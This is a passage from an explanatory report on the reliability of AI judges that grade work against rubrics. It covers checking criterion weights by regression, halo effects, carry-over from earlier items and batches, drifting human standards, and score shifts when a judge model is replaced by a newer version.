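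These results are far better than those of Bagaria and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B, and finance experts made the examples by hand. The spreadsheet criteria are also unusually concrete. One, for example, requires numbers to be right-aligned. Where professional conventions vary, MBABench-2.0 specifies one in a set of house standards that every agent receives, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether an alternative is acceptable. These results don't show that the same judge could detect an unoriginal research question equally well, especially given how many overclaims the judges in Chen and colleagues' study missed.

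A judge can be better at detecting a fault in one direction than in the other. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 chatbot replies with deliberate conflicts between criteria, such as factual errors in natural-sounding text. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% (about two of 14) of those labelled too verbose. A language model wrote both the replies and the labels, so some of these misses may be reasonable disagreements. Still, a tester who planted only replies that were too short would have overestimated how well the judge applied the length criterion.

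A judge can miss a planted fault because the rubric is poor or because the judge can't see the fault. *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and measures how often a rubric passes faulty work or fails sound work. It treats what the judge can see as a separate source of error. For example, if a judge sees only the values displayed in a spreadsheet, no improvement to the rubric will help it find a number typed into a formula.

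A tester can also check whether the judge scores each criterion separately by planting a fault relevant to one criterion and looking at the scores on the others. If adding spelling mistakes lowers a proposal's feasibility score, the judge is basing that score partly on something other than feasibility.

### Estimating the weights the judge applied

Many rubrics say how much each criterion should count. If the judge gives an overall score as well as a score for each criterion, the tester can estimate the weights it actually used with a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the overall scores:

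overall = b₀ + b₁ × importance + b₂ × feasibility + b₃ × clarity + error

In this invented example, the rubric gives importance a weight of 0.50 and feasibility and clarity 0.25 each.

| Proposal | Importance | Feasibility | Clarity | Total under the rubric | Judge's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
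| D | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| E | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| F | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Comparing pairs of proposals shows which weights the judge used. Proposals A and E differ only in clarity, where E scores 4 points higher. E's overall score is 2 points higher, so clarity has a weight of 2/4 = 0.50. B and E differ only in importance, by 4 points, and their overall scores differ by 1, so importance has a weight of 0.25. Comparing C with D gives feasibility a weight of 0.25. The judge has swapped the rubric's weights for importance and clarity. Yet it gives the correct total for four of the six proposals, and its totals have a correlation of 0.82 with the rubric's, so someone who checked only the totals might well miss the swap.

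Real scores are noisy and seldom come in such convenient pairs, so the regression needs many more items, preferably dozens per criterion. It also gives R², the share of the variation in overall scores that the criterion scores explain. In this example, R² is 1 even though the weights are wrong.

The weights can also look right when R² is low. Rao and Callison-Burch used this method to recover the points that teaching assistants had given for each criterion in a chemistry exam. On three of the four questions, R² was at least 0.985 and the weights were close to 1 or 2 points, as expected. On the other question, the weights were just as close to the expected values, but R² was only 0.542. One reason was that 13 answers had received full marks without any criterion ticked, because the graders had marked them as a whole. The regression had no constant term (b₀), so answers with no ticks couldn't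 influence the weights. A tester therefore needs both the weights and R², since a grader can use the right weights on most answers and skip the criteria on others.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures adherence by R² alone, allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. It quotes earlier results ranging from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, and attributes the unexplained variation (90% for the first judge and 26% for the second) to implicit bias. But that unexplained variation also includes random noise. If only 80% of the variation in a judge's overall scores comes from real differences between items, criterion scores from a separate run can't explain much more than 80%, however faithfully the judge follows the rubric.

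#### Correlated criteria and halo effects

The regression can separate two criteria only if some items score high on one and low on the other. Without proposals A and B, importance and clarity are equal in every remaining row of the table. The rubric's weights and the swapped weights then predict the same totals, and the regression can establish only that the two weights add up to 0.75. A strong correlation between two criteria causes a milder version of this problem. If the correlation is r, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). For a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 5.3, so the tester needs about five times as many items for the same precision.

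A halo effect, in which a general impression of the work influences the score on every criterion, is harder to deal with. In the extreme case, the judge gives a proposal a 7 overall and then repeats the 7 for every criterion. Any set of weights that adds up to 1 will fit these scores perfectly, so R² is 1 even if the judge's impression came entirely from the prose. To guard against this, the tester can collect the criterion scores in separate sessions or from people, and include items like A and B that do well on some criteria and poorly on others.

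The points a rubric assigns to each criterion are a poor guide to how much that criterion influences the result, because a criterion has no measurable weight when every score on it is the same. The Korean writing rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) gives 10 of its 100 points for spelling if errors stay below 1% of the words, and every rating in the LLM group was the full 10. Those points raised all the totals equally, so they couldn't affect the ranking within that group.

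If a tester wants particular weights, it is safest to ask the judge only for the criterion scores and calculate the total separately. *JudgeProfile* (2026) offers some support. For each judge, it selected the six attributes with the largest weights in a fit to reference labels, then compared describing them to the judge in a rubric with combining them using fitted weights. The calculation did better by 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points on three open models. The gain is modest, and the fitted weights may have carried more detail than the written criteria.

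### Agreement on the criteria that count most

Calculating the total separately ensures that the weights are applied correctly, but an error on a heavily weighted criterion then changes the total more. Rao and Callison-Burch examined whether two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, agreed more on important criteria. Both judges assessed three AI research systems' answers to ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. Its criteria have weights of 1 for nice-to-have details, 2 for supporting points and 3 for core findings.

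| Weight of the criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |
| All | 2,793 | 78.5% | 0.532 |

The judges agreed least about minor details, which limits the effect on the totals. But they agreed no better on core findings than on supporting points. For the top-ranked system, Gemini DeepResearch, kappa on core findings was only 0.314. In three quarters of all disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash accepted what Sonnet rejected, so much of the problem is a difference in strictness. Nobody checked which judge was right. Even when the judges agree, they may not be following the criteria, because both may misread a criterion in the same way.

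Disagreement also seems to depend on the kind of criterion. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects to giving all criteria equal weight, since an uncertain verdict on tone then counts as much as a near-certain one on length. But giving uncertain criteria less weight changes what the total measures. If a funder cares most about originality, and originality is hard to judge, reducing its weight would make the score steadier but less representative of what the funder cares about. Collecting more votes on originality would cost more but preserve the funder's priorities.

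### Judging one criterion at a time

Autorubric sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request by default, so the judge can't copy its verdict on one criterion to the next. A general impression of the work can still affect every verdict. Separate verdicts also show which criteria the work failed.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared this with showing the judge the whole rubric at once. Three inexpensive judges gave about 5,000 verdicts each way on nine human-labelled sets of essays, dialogues and answers. A positive change in the table means the judge was more accurate with the whole rubric.

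| Judge | Change in accuracy, all nine sets | Change without learner essays | Verdicts changed, beyond repeat noise | Cost of separate requests relative to whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 | 9.5 points | 1.82 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 | 3.5 points | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 | 10.3 points | 1.23 times |

Splitting the rubric changed many verdicts without making them more accurate overall. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), only four showed a statistically significant difference, two in each direction. Both gains for the whole rubric were on the learner essays, where the judges matched few of the human scores either way. Luna's accuracy there rose from 14% to 20%, and it became less harsh. Its accuracy on syntax rose from 13.2% to 30.6%, but its accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to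 32.6%. The two sets of runs were eight days apart and used undated model names, so a model update may have caused some of the changes.

Using separate requests took 4.9 times as many calls but cost at most 1.82 times as much. Most of the cost came from the text the judges generated, and they had to reason about and explain every criterion in either format.

Splitting a rubric can also remove context that a criterion depends on. One question in the chemistry exam awarded 2 points for fully explaining a relationship and 1 point for partially explaining it. In one test of Autorubric, Gemini 3 Flash judged the criteria separately and matched the teaching assistants on the partial explanation in only 5 of 32 answers. It tended to award the point when they hadn't. This is probably because a full explanation contains a partial one, so a judge that sees only the second criterion will award the point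 for a full explanation too, and a student can get 3 points for something worth 2. Showing judges the whole rubric may not prevent this, because it changed the three newer judges' accuracy on the same exam by no more than 2.2 points. It would be safer to rewrite the criterion as "partially but not fully explains the relationship", which a judge can apply without seeing the others.

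## How standards move during grading and between sessions

An AI judge may grade the tenth proposal more strictly than the first, even if it scores each criterion separately. Earlier items and grades in its context can affect the next verdict. The people running the evaluation may also revise the criteria after reading some of the work, and over months they may come to expect more from similar work. Starting a new session for each item only prevents earlier items and grades from affecting later verdicts.

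### Earlier scores in the context

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number already seen, even an irrelevant one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic experiment by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, while those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

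*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg et al., 2024) reported a similar effect in AI judges. When GPT models scored several qualities of a summary in one reply, the earlier scores influenced the later ones. Some of this influence is legitimate, because a coherent summary is often fluent too, but it was strong enough to make the scores worse. Those models are now old, but more recently *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging several criteria in one call lowered agreement between repeated judgements in seven of eight settings.

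Kapetanovic and colleagues studied how models score a piece of work when an earlier score for it stays in the context, as it might when a judge re-scores a revised draft. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers labelled the text a revision in the prompt and included an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without this information. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

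| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |

This may not be anchoring in the strict sense. In follow-up tests on a few models, including a prior score made a large difference, but the size of that score made little. A judge drawn towards the number should have reacted more to a 0.5 than to a 3.5. Perhaps the judges inferred that someone had already rejected the draft, which is reasonable when the prompt presents the score as genuine. But a judge that relies on that inference isn't giving an independent second opinion, which is what it was asked for. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the experiment didn't test whether a high one would have raised the verdict.

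Telling the judge to disregard the information didn't reduce the total effect in the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried it, and neither did asking for reasoning first. Deleting the old score is safer.

### Other items in the same prompt

Teams often put many items into one prompt to avoid paying for the same instructions repeatedly. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested how much this affects the verdicts. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged items in batches of 25, deciding whether online comments were harmful and whether students' short answers were correct. The researchers then shuffled the same 2,000 items per task into new batches.

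Placing the items in new batches changed between 11% and 22% of the decisions, while renaming their labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions. In one example, a human grader marked a student's answer, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", as correct. Qwen3-4B marked it correct when grading it alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third, assigning its chosen mark a probability of at least 85% each time.

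An accuracy check could easily miss this. The judges' ability to separate good items from bad ones hardly changed, because some items moved up while others moved down. Small disturbances in the scores can also change a surprising number of decisions. Suppose the judge has a hidden score for each item and accepts those above the median. If the batch accounts for a share D of the variance in these scores, two random batches give an item different decisions with probability

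arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

When D is 1%, 4.5% of decisions differ, and when D is 10%, 14.4% do.

An overall score can improve while most of the changed decisions are wrong. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) used models to decide which studies belonged in a literature review. F2 is a score that rewards finding relevant studies more than excluding irrelevant ones. In one review, batching raised F2 from 0.37 to 0.46, but only 29 of the 101 studies that batching moved from "exclude" to "include" belonged in the review.

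Shuffling each batch and taking a majority vote over nine orderings still left 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches, partly because the same items still shared the prompt. The majority verdict from fifteen different random batches disagreed with the single-item verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of items. The single-item verdict isn't necessarily better, because when the two disagreed, human labels matched the batch majority more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

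A student's mark shouldn't depend on whose answers were in the same prompt. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. Much of the extra cost disappears if the provider stores the shared instructions and charges less for reusing them. Batching is less of a problem on clear-cut tasks. When the models rated reviews from one to five stars, putting the reviews in new batches changed whether a review counted as positive in less than 4% of cases.

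### Pulled towards verdicts, pushed away from items

A judge grading a batch reads the other items and also writes verdicts on them. Xie and Alanwar separated the effects of the two by editing the judge's reply partway through. Swapping in verdicts from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the next decisions, and swapping in another batch's texts changed 9% to 26%.

The decisions recorded in past cases and the facts of those cases can shift a model's judgements in opposite directions. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on borderline requests, such as refunds, under a written policy. Each model saw three past cases from a database before deciding. When the researchers changed the recorded decisions from denials to approvals, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 42 percentage points more of the requests. When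 they hid the decisions, it approved 26 points fewer after seeing cases whose facts supported approval than after seeing cases whose facts supported denial.

The request probably looked weaker beside strong cases. If the policy sets a two-hour limit on play, a customer who has played for three hours looks worse next to three customers who stayed under the limit. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so it wasn't just a correction of lenient verdicts.

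These past cases were near-copies of the request, which is unusual in grading. When Yao and colleagues used near-copies of a different request, the recorded decisions shifted approval by only 9 points, but the facts still shifted it by 22 in the opposite direction. If the two effects add up, strong cases recorded as approvals would raise approval of a near-copy by about 16 points and lower approval of a different request by about 13. Grading essays on different subjects is more like the second situation, so strong essays would probably make the next one look worse.

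Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found a similar pattern in judgements of research proposals. Three commercial AI judges accepted or rejected the same 30 proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

Some of this gap could arise even if the judge had no memory. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after a rejection, which usually means a weak proposal, the others are slightly stronger on average. With 30 proposals, this can explain at most 1/29, or 3.4 points. The observed gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.9. Li and Ding also found the effect in all three judges with a model that adjusts for the proposals' quality:

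log-odds of acceptance = quality + β × (previous one accepted) + γ × (first in batch) + u

The formula shows the version that looks back one verdict, which was enough for Gemini. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed three.

The term u is the judge's leniency in a particular batch, and it affected verdicts more than the previous verdict did. With Gemini, a proposal with a 50% chance of a favourable verdict in an average batch would have a 66% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and a 34% chance in one that was one standard deviation stricter. With GPT-5.4-mini, the chances would be 75% and 25%. Every batch contained the same proposals, so these differences must come from their order or from random variation in the judge.

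If a team has to use batches, it can choose the orders so that each item appears equally often in every position and directly after every other item. For four items, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB do this. This arrangement, called a Williams design, spreads the carry-over from one item to the next evenly, which helps in finding the best item, but each verdict still depends on the batch.

Long conversations seem to have a smaller effect. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked twelve models yes-or-no questions, such as whether code was ready for production, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The answers shifted by about five points on average, and by more when the model was already unsure about an item. Fifty earlier questions had no more effect than five.

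The direction of this shift is unclear. Temkit describes it as a pull towards the earlier answers, but the average bias score is −0.054, and the study defines a negative score as a move away from them. The earlier conversations also seem to have paired "yes" with good items and "no" with bad ones, so the two influences that Yao and colleagues separated may have partly cancelled each other out.

### The fresh-session test

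To measure carry-over, a tester can judge the same target item alone, after strong items and after weak items.

1. Choose several target items, including borderline ones. Use separate runs to find the borderline ones, because an item that looked borderline by chance will drift back towards its usual score when the judge scores it again.
2. Collect strong and weak items of similar length and topic, and have people confirm their quality.
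3. Judge each target in a fresh session, after five strong items and after five weak items, with the same rubric and settings. The judge grades the earlier items too.
4. Draw the earlier items and their order at random for each run, and alternate between the three conditions so that an update to the model can't affect only one of them.

Two figures summarise the result:

carry-over = average after strong items − average after weak items

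session shift = average of those two averages − average in a fresh session

If a proposal averages 6.8 in a fresh session, 6.1 after strong proposals and 6.9 after weak ones, the carry-over is −0.8 and the session shift is −0.3. Negative carry-over means the judge grades a proposal lower after strong proposals than after weak ones. Positive carry-over means high grades lead to more high grades. A negative session shift means the judge is stricter, on average, after grading other work than in a fresh session.

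Yagubyan found a standard deviation of 0.6 for repeated scores, which means the difference between two averages of 20 scores has a standard error of 0.19. Twenty runs per condition would therefore show a carry-over of −0.8 clearly but could easily miss one of −0.2. Extra target items are usually more useful than extra runs, because many runs on one proposal show only how the judge treats that proposal.

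A carry-over near zero may mean that two real effects have cancelled out. To check, the tester can write the earlier grades into the conversation and give strong items low grades in half the runs. A further condition with unrelated text of the same length would show whether a long context alone affects the score.

The evidence for quality judgements is thin, because none of these experiments ran the full test on long work such as essays. Li and Ding used research proposals but didn't control whether strong or weak ones came first, and Temkit used short items with yes-or-no answers. There is even less evidence about memory carried between sessions. Yao and colleagues took their past cases from a database, and a judge's own notes from an earlier session might affect it differently.

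### Criteria that change during grading

People also change their standards while they grade, often deliberately. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen. This tool suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match those marks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to do some grading to work out what their criteria were. Some changed their earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this change in standards criteria drift.

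Someone grading medical answers for accuracy and brevity might find that the twelfth answer meets both criteria but leaves out the maximum dose. The grader then adds a criterion about safety information and realises that three answers that passed earlier should have failed.

Models also change their criteria after seeing an output. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from experts, ordinary users and five language models for tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Each group wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then again after seeing an output. The three groups' criteria became more alike the second time because they all referred to features of that output. Experts reacted to its errors and ordinary users to its gaps, but the models did neither. A model that writes a rubric after reading a flawed answer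 may therefore treat the flaws as part of the standard.

This is one reason to regard drift as an error. Another is that early and late grades measure different things, and the final rubric depends on which outputs the grader saw. Choosing criteria after seeing the results can also favour a preferred candidate, just as choosing wordings after seeing the results can.

The argument for letting standards change during grading is that nobody can foresee every way an answer might fail. A grader who refused to add the criterion about doses would be consistent but would keep passing dangerous answers. An AI judge with a fixed rubric and a fresh session for each item might also keep passing them.

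When a grader's criteria change during grading, I think the change is learning if the grader would endorse the new criterion for every item. The mistake is then leaving the old grades unrevised. To check whether grading order shaped the rubric, a team can have two people grade the same outputs in opposite orders. If they end up with different criteria, the order may be the cause, although the two people may simply have different tastes. A team can develop its criteria on a sample, stop changing them, and then regrade everything, including the sample. It should test the AI judge on outputs that nobody used to write the rubric. Otherwise, some of the judge's apparent mistakes may come from labels that follow an older version of the rubric.

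### People became harder to please

Standards can also move too slowly for anyone to notice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters there can say that both answers are bad instead of picking one. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and within the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

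Seventeen of the eighteen unchanged models with the most data drew significantly more of these votes over time. Someone who looked at each of the seventeen separately might have concluded that it had got worse. The researchers then estimated a shared effect for each month from pairs that didn't include the model in question. Subtracting this effect reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

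The subtraction shows that the models shared the trend, but harder questions could have caused that as well as rising standards. The evidence for rising standards therefore comes from other comparisons. The trend was still 1.30 points a month for easy English questions, and 1.90 when the researchers compared each voter only with themselves (using an identifier based on the network address). People who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. But the data don't include the text of the questions, so slightly harder questions may explain part of the trend.

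Choices between answers were much steadier. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. People also weren't harsher immediately after seeing a stronger model, so the kind of carry-over found in Li and Ding's batches doesn't explain the shift in their standards. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have moved at a different pace since.

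### Checking a judge against labels from different dates

Rising human standards can make an unchanged AI judge look worse. Suppose that in January a judge and a group of people reject the same 17% of a set of answers. By August, the people reject those answers and another 13% of the set, about what seven months of drift at the 2024 rate of 1.91 points a month would produce. Raw agreement falls from 100% to 87% and Cohen's kappa from 1 to 0.65, although the judge's verdicts haven't changed. A team that had updated the model in the meantime might wrongly blame the update for the drop.

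The most direct check is to have people relabel a fixed set of stored answers, called an anchor set, at each date without seeing the old labels. Suppose people reject 20% of the anchor set in January and 30% in August, while rejections of a product's latest answers rise from 25% to 28%. The product has improved by 7 points relative to the anchor set, even though its own rejection rate rose by 3. If harder questions caused the trend on Chatbot Arena, labels on the anchor set should hardly change, because its questions are fixed.

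Subtracting the change in the anchor set assumes that the standard moved by about the same amount for all answers. On Chatbot Arena, the monthly rise was similar for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of pairs (1.63, 1.76 and 1.75 points). The assumption can't hold at the extremes, because people can't reject more of an anchor set they already reject completely.

Pairwise labels probably age better than labels such as "acceptable", so a team with only old labels should rely more on the pairwise ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out that not all drift needs correcting, because users' needs may have grown. A team that wants to know whether today's users will be satisfied should check its judge against recent labels, while one measuring progress since 2023 should keep the 2023 standard.

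## Replacing the judge with a new version

An AI judge's scores can also change because the judge has changed, even if people's standards haven't. Version shift is the change in verdicts when a new model replaces the judge while the prompt and items stay the same. A team may choose the new model, or the provider may switch models without notice. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that earlier results may then be impossible to reproduce.

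Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve hosted models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs of an older and a newer model. They also re-scored the same 12 essays at intervals, to detect any unannounced change in the models. Partway through the project, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable because its provider had restricted access to it as an old model.

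| Replacement | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to be chance, and they went in both directions. Correlation with human scores is a poor way to detect such shifts, because it ignores the average. Sonnet 4.6 correlated slightly better with the human scores than Sonnet 4.5 did (0.53 against 0.51), although it gave 133 fewer points. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 could easily conclude that its students had got worse.

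### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge with a formula. The judge assesses an item on several criteria, weights those assessments, adds an offset and converts the total into a score:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment on one criterion, such as soundness or novelty. These assessments are latent, meaning that nobody observes them directly. The w's are weights, b is the offset, and g converts the total into a score, with a higher total always giving a higher score. A new version can change the offset, the weights or the conversion.

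In this invented example, the old judge averages soundness and novelty. The last three columns show new judges that each differ from it in one way.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Offset raised by 1 | Soundness weighted 75% | Conversion flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
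| E | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 7 |

If the new judge scores every proposal one point higher, the ranking stays the same, but four proposals reach the pass mark of 7 instead of two. Calibration corrects this, either by subtracting one point from each new score or by raising the pass mark to 8.

Calibration also works if all the weights grow or shrink in the same proportion. If each new weight is c times the old one, with c positive, and u is the old total, then

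new total = c(u − old offset) + new offset

A higher old total always gives a higher new total, so one conversion table can translate every old score.

Changing the relative weights makes B and C trade places, so a funder with money for two proposals would now choose A and C instead of A and B. Calibration can't repair this, because C and D both scored 6 before and now score 7 and 5, and no formula that uses only the old score can turn a 6 into both. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the relative weights change and the items vary enough on the criteria, some pairs must reverse. The team has to rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge. Comparing averages wouldn't reveal the problem here, because the average is 6.2 both before and after.

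Flattening the conversion from old scores to new ones destroys resolution, the ability to tell items apart. The last judge adds 6.4 to a tenth of the old score and rounds to a whole number, so every proposal gets 7. Calibration cannot restore the lost differences, so the team should not use this judge.

### Three open-weight replacements

Zhang and Yang studied open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep unchanged. They replaced Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2. The two Qwen models are the same size, as are the two Mistral models, while Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters. The judges scored 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the soundness of these submissions and identified flaws in them. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing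 their prompts, measures and analysis in writing before each stage began. They logged 17 later amendments, several of which added exploratory analyses.

Forty-eight of the proposals formed an anchor set for comparing the two versions of each judge. Twelve were clean, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary proposals. The other 300 made up the wider pool, and the pool figures for Qwen and Gemma come from 220 of them. The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, relative to the spread within each group.

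| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation, old to new | Pairs tied under new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 86% |

These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Qwen became more lenient on both sets. Gemma's shift on the pool is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, and its shift on the anchors was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Qwen and Gemma also became much better at separating clean proposals from flawed ones, while Mistral lost most of its ability to do so.

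Zhang and Yang had each judge score the pool twice and compared the rankings using the Kendall correlation, to distinguish a changed order from the variation that appears when the same judge repeats its scoring.

| Family | Old judge with itself | New judge with itself | Old judge with new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

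If replacing a judge changed only the origin of its scoring scale, the old and new versions should agree about as well as two runs of the same version. They agreed less in all three model families. The difference was small for Qwen, and Zhang and Yang describe its shift as mainly a change of origin.

They also report that even the best linear conversion from old scores to new ones did not remove most of the differences on individual proposals. For Qwen, it reduced the standard deviation of those differences by only 7%. But most of that variation was random noise between repeat runs, which no conversion could remove. When the researchers measured the differences again using the second run, the two sets correlated at only 0.25. The 7% is therefore weak evidence that calibrating Qwen would fail.

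For Gemma the same correlation was 0.81, so its two versions ranked some proposals differently. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the top third. The drop in rank correlation is better evidence of a changed order than this reversal, which Zhang and Yang treat as the clearest sign. A judge that kept the same ranking but spread its scores more widely would also give weak proposals lower scores and strong ones higher scores.

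Gemma 4 also ranked the papers more like the reviewers did. Its scores correlated with their soundness ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. Memory may explain some of this, because the newer models recognised some of the published papers, and those tended to have better reviews. Still, a team that kept Gemma 3 for consistency would probably be keeping a worse judge.

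Zhang and Yang report that replacing the old Mistral judge with Mistral-Small 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Choosing at random would change about 70%, so the new selection was close to random. The 59% figure is doubtful, though, because a later analysis in the same paper gives a range of 34% to 52% for the three replacements. The new judge gave 93% of the pool the same score, so the selection depends heavily on how the software breaks ties, which may explain the discrepancy. The old judge was also noisy, and changed 38% of its own selection when it ran again.

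### Supplying the same facts

Perhaps the versions gave different scores because one contains more knowledge than the other. Qwen 3.6 could name the paper behind 29% of the proposals, while Qwen 3.5 could name only 12%. If knowledge caused the gap in scores, giving both versions the same facts should close it.

Zhang and Yang had a model from another family extract about six neutral facts from each proposal, such as which algorithm it modified and which datasets it would use. Both versions of each judge then scored the proposal with these facts attached. As a placebo, the researchers also attached general statements about the research area that contained nothing about the proposal. The table shows the gap between the old and new versions on the 128 proposals in this test.

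| Family | Rubric only | With facts about the proposal | With placebo statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The real facts closed only 0.06 standard deviations of the gap on average, which wasn't significantly different from zero. The placebo statements closed more of it, but the difference wasn't significant either. The small effect therefore seems to come from attaching extra text, regardless of its content.

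Zhang and Yang conclude that the versions differ in how they turn evidence into scores, not in what they know. The test supports this only for neutral background facts. These covered about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found, leaving out most of what should have decided the score. For a proposal about contextual bandits, a type of machine-learning problem, the facts included the names of four datasets but not the main weakness, a possible loss of theoretical guarantees.

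The researchers also tried lists of defects drawn from the reviewers' comments. On flawed proposals, these narrowed the gap by 0.33 for Qwen but by only 0.05 for Gemma. A follow-up with Mistral found no effect, but its margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as Qwen's. Nobody has tried giving both versions a careful expert assessment of each proposal.

Another possible explanation is that the new version finds different defects. Zhang and Yang had a separate model compare the old and new versions' written reasons for each proposal's score. Among proposals whose score moved by at least a point, the reasons were essentially the same in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the new version cited different defects. If this explanation is right, the formula above is too simple, because it assumes that both versions form the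 same assessments and only combine them differently. However, no person checked the comparisons, and a judge's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

### Why Mistral's scores collapsed on proposals but not on code

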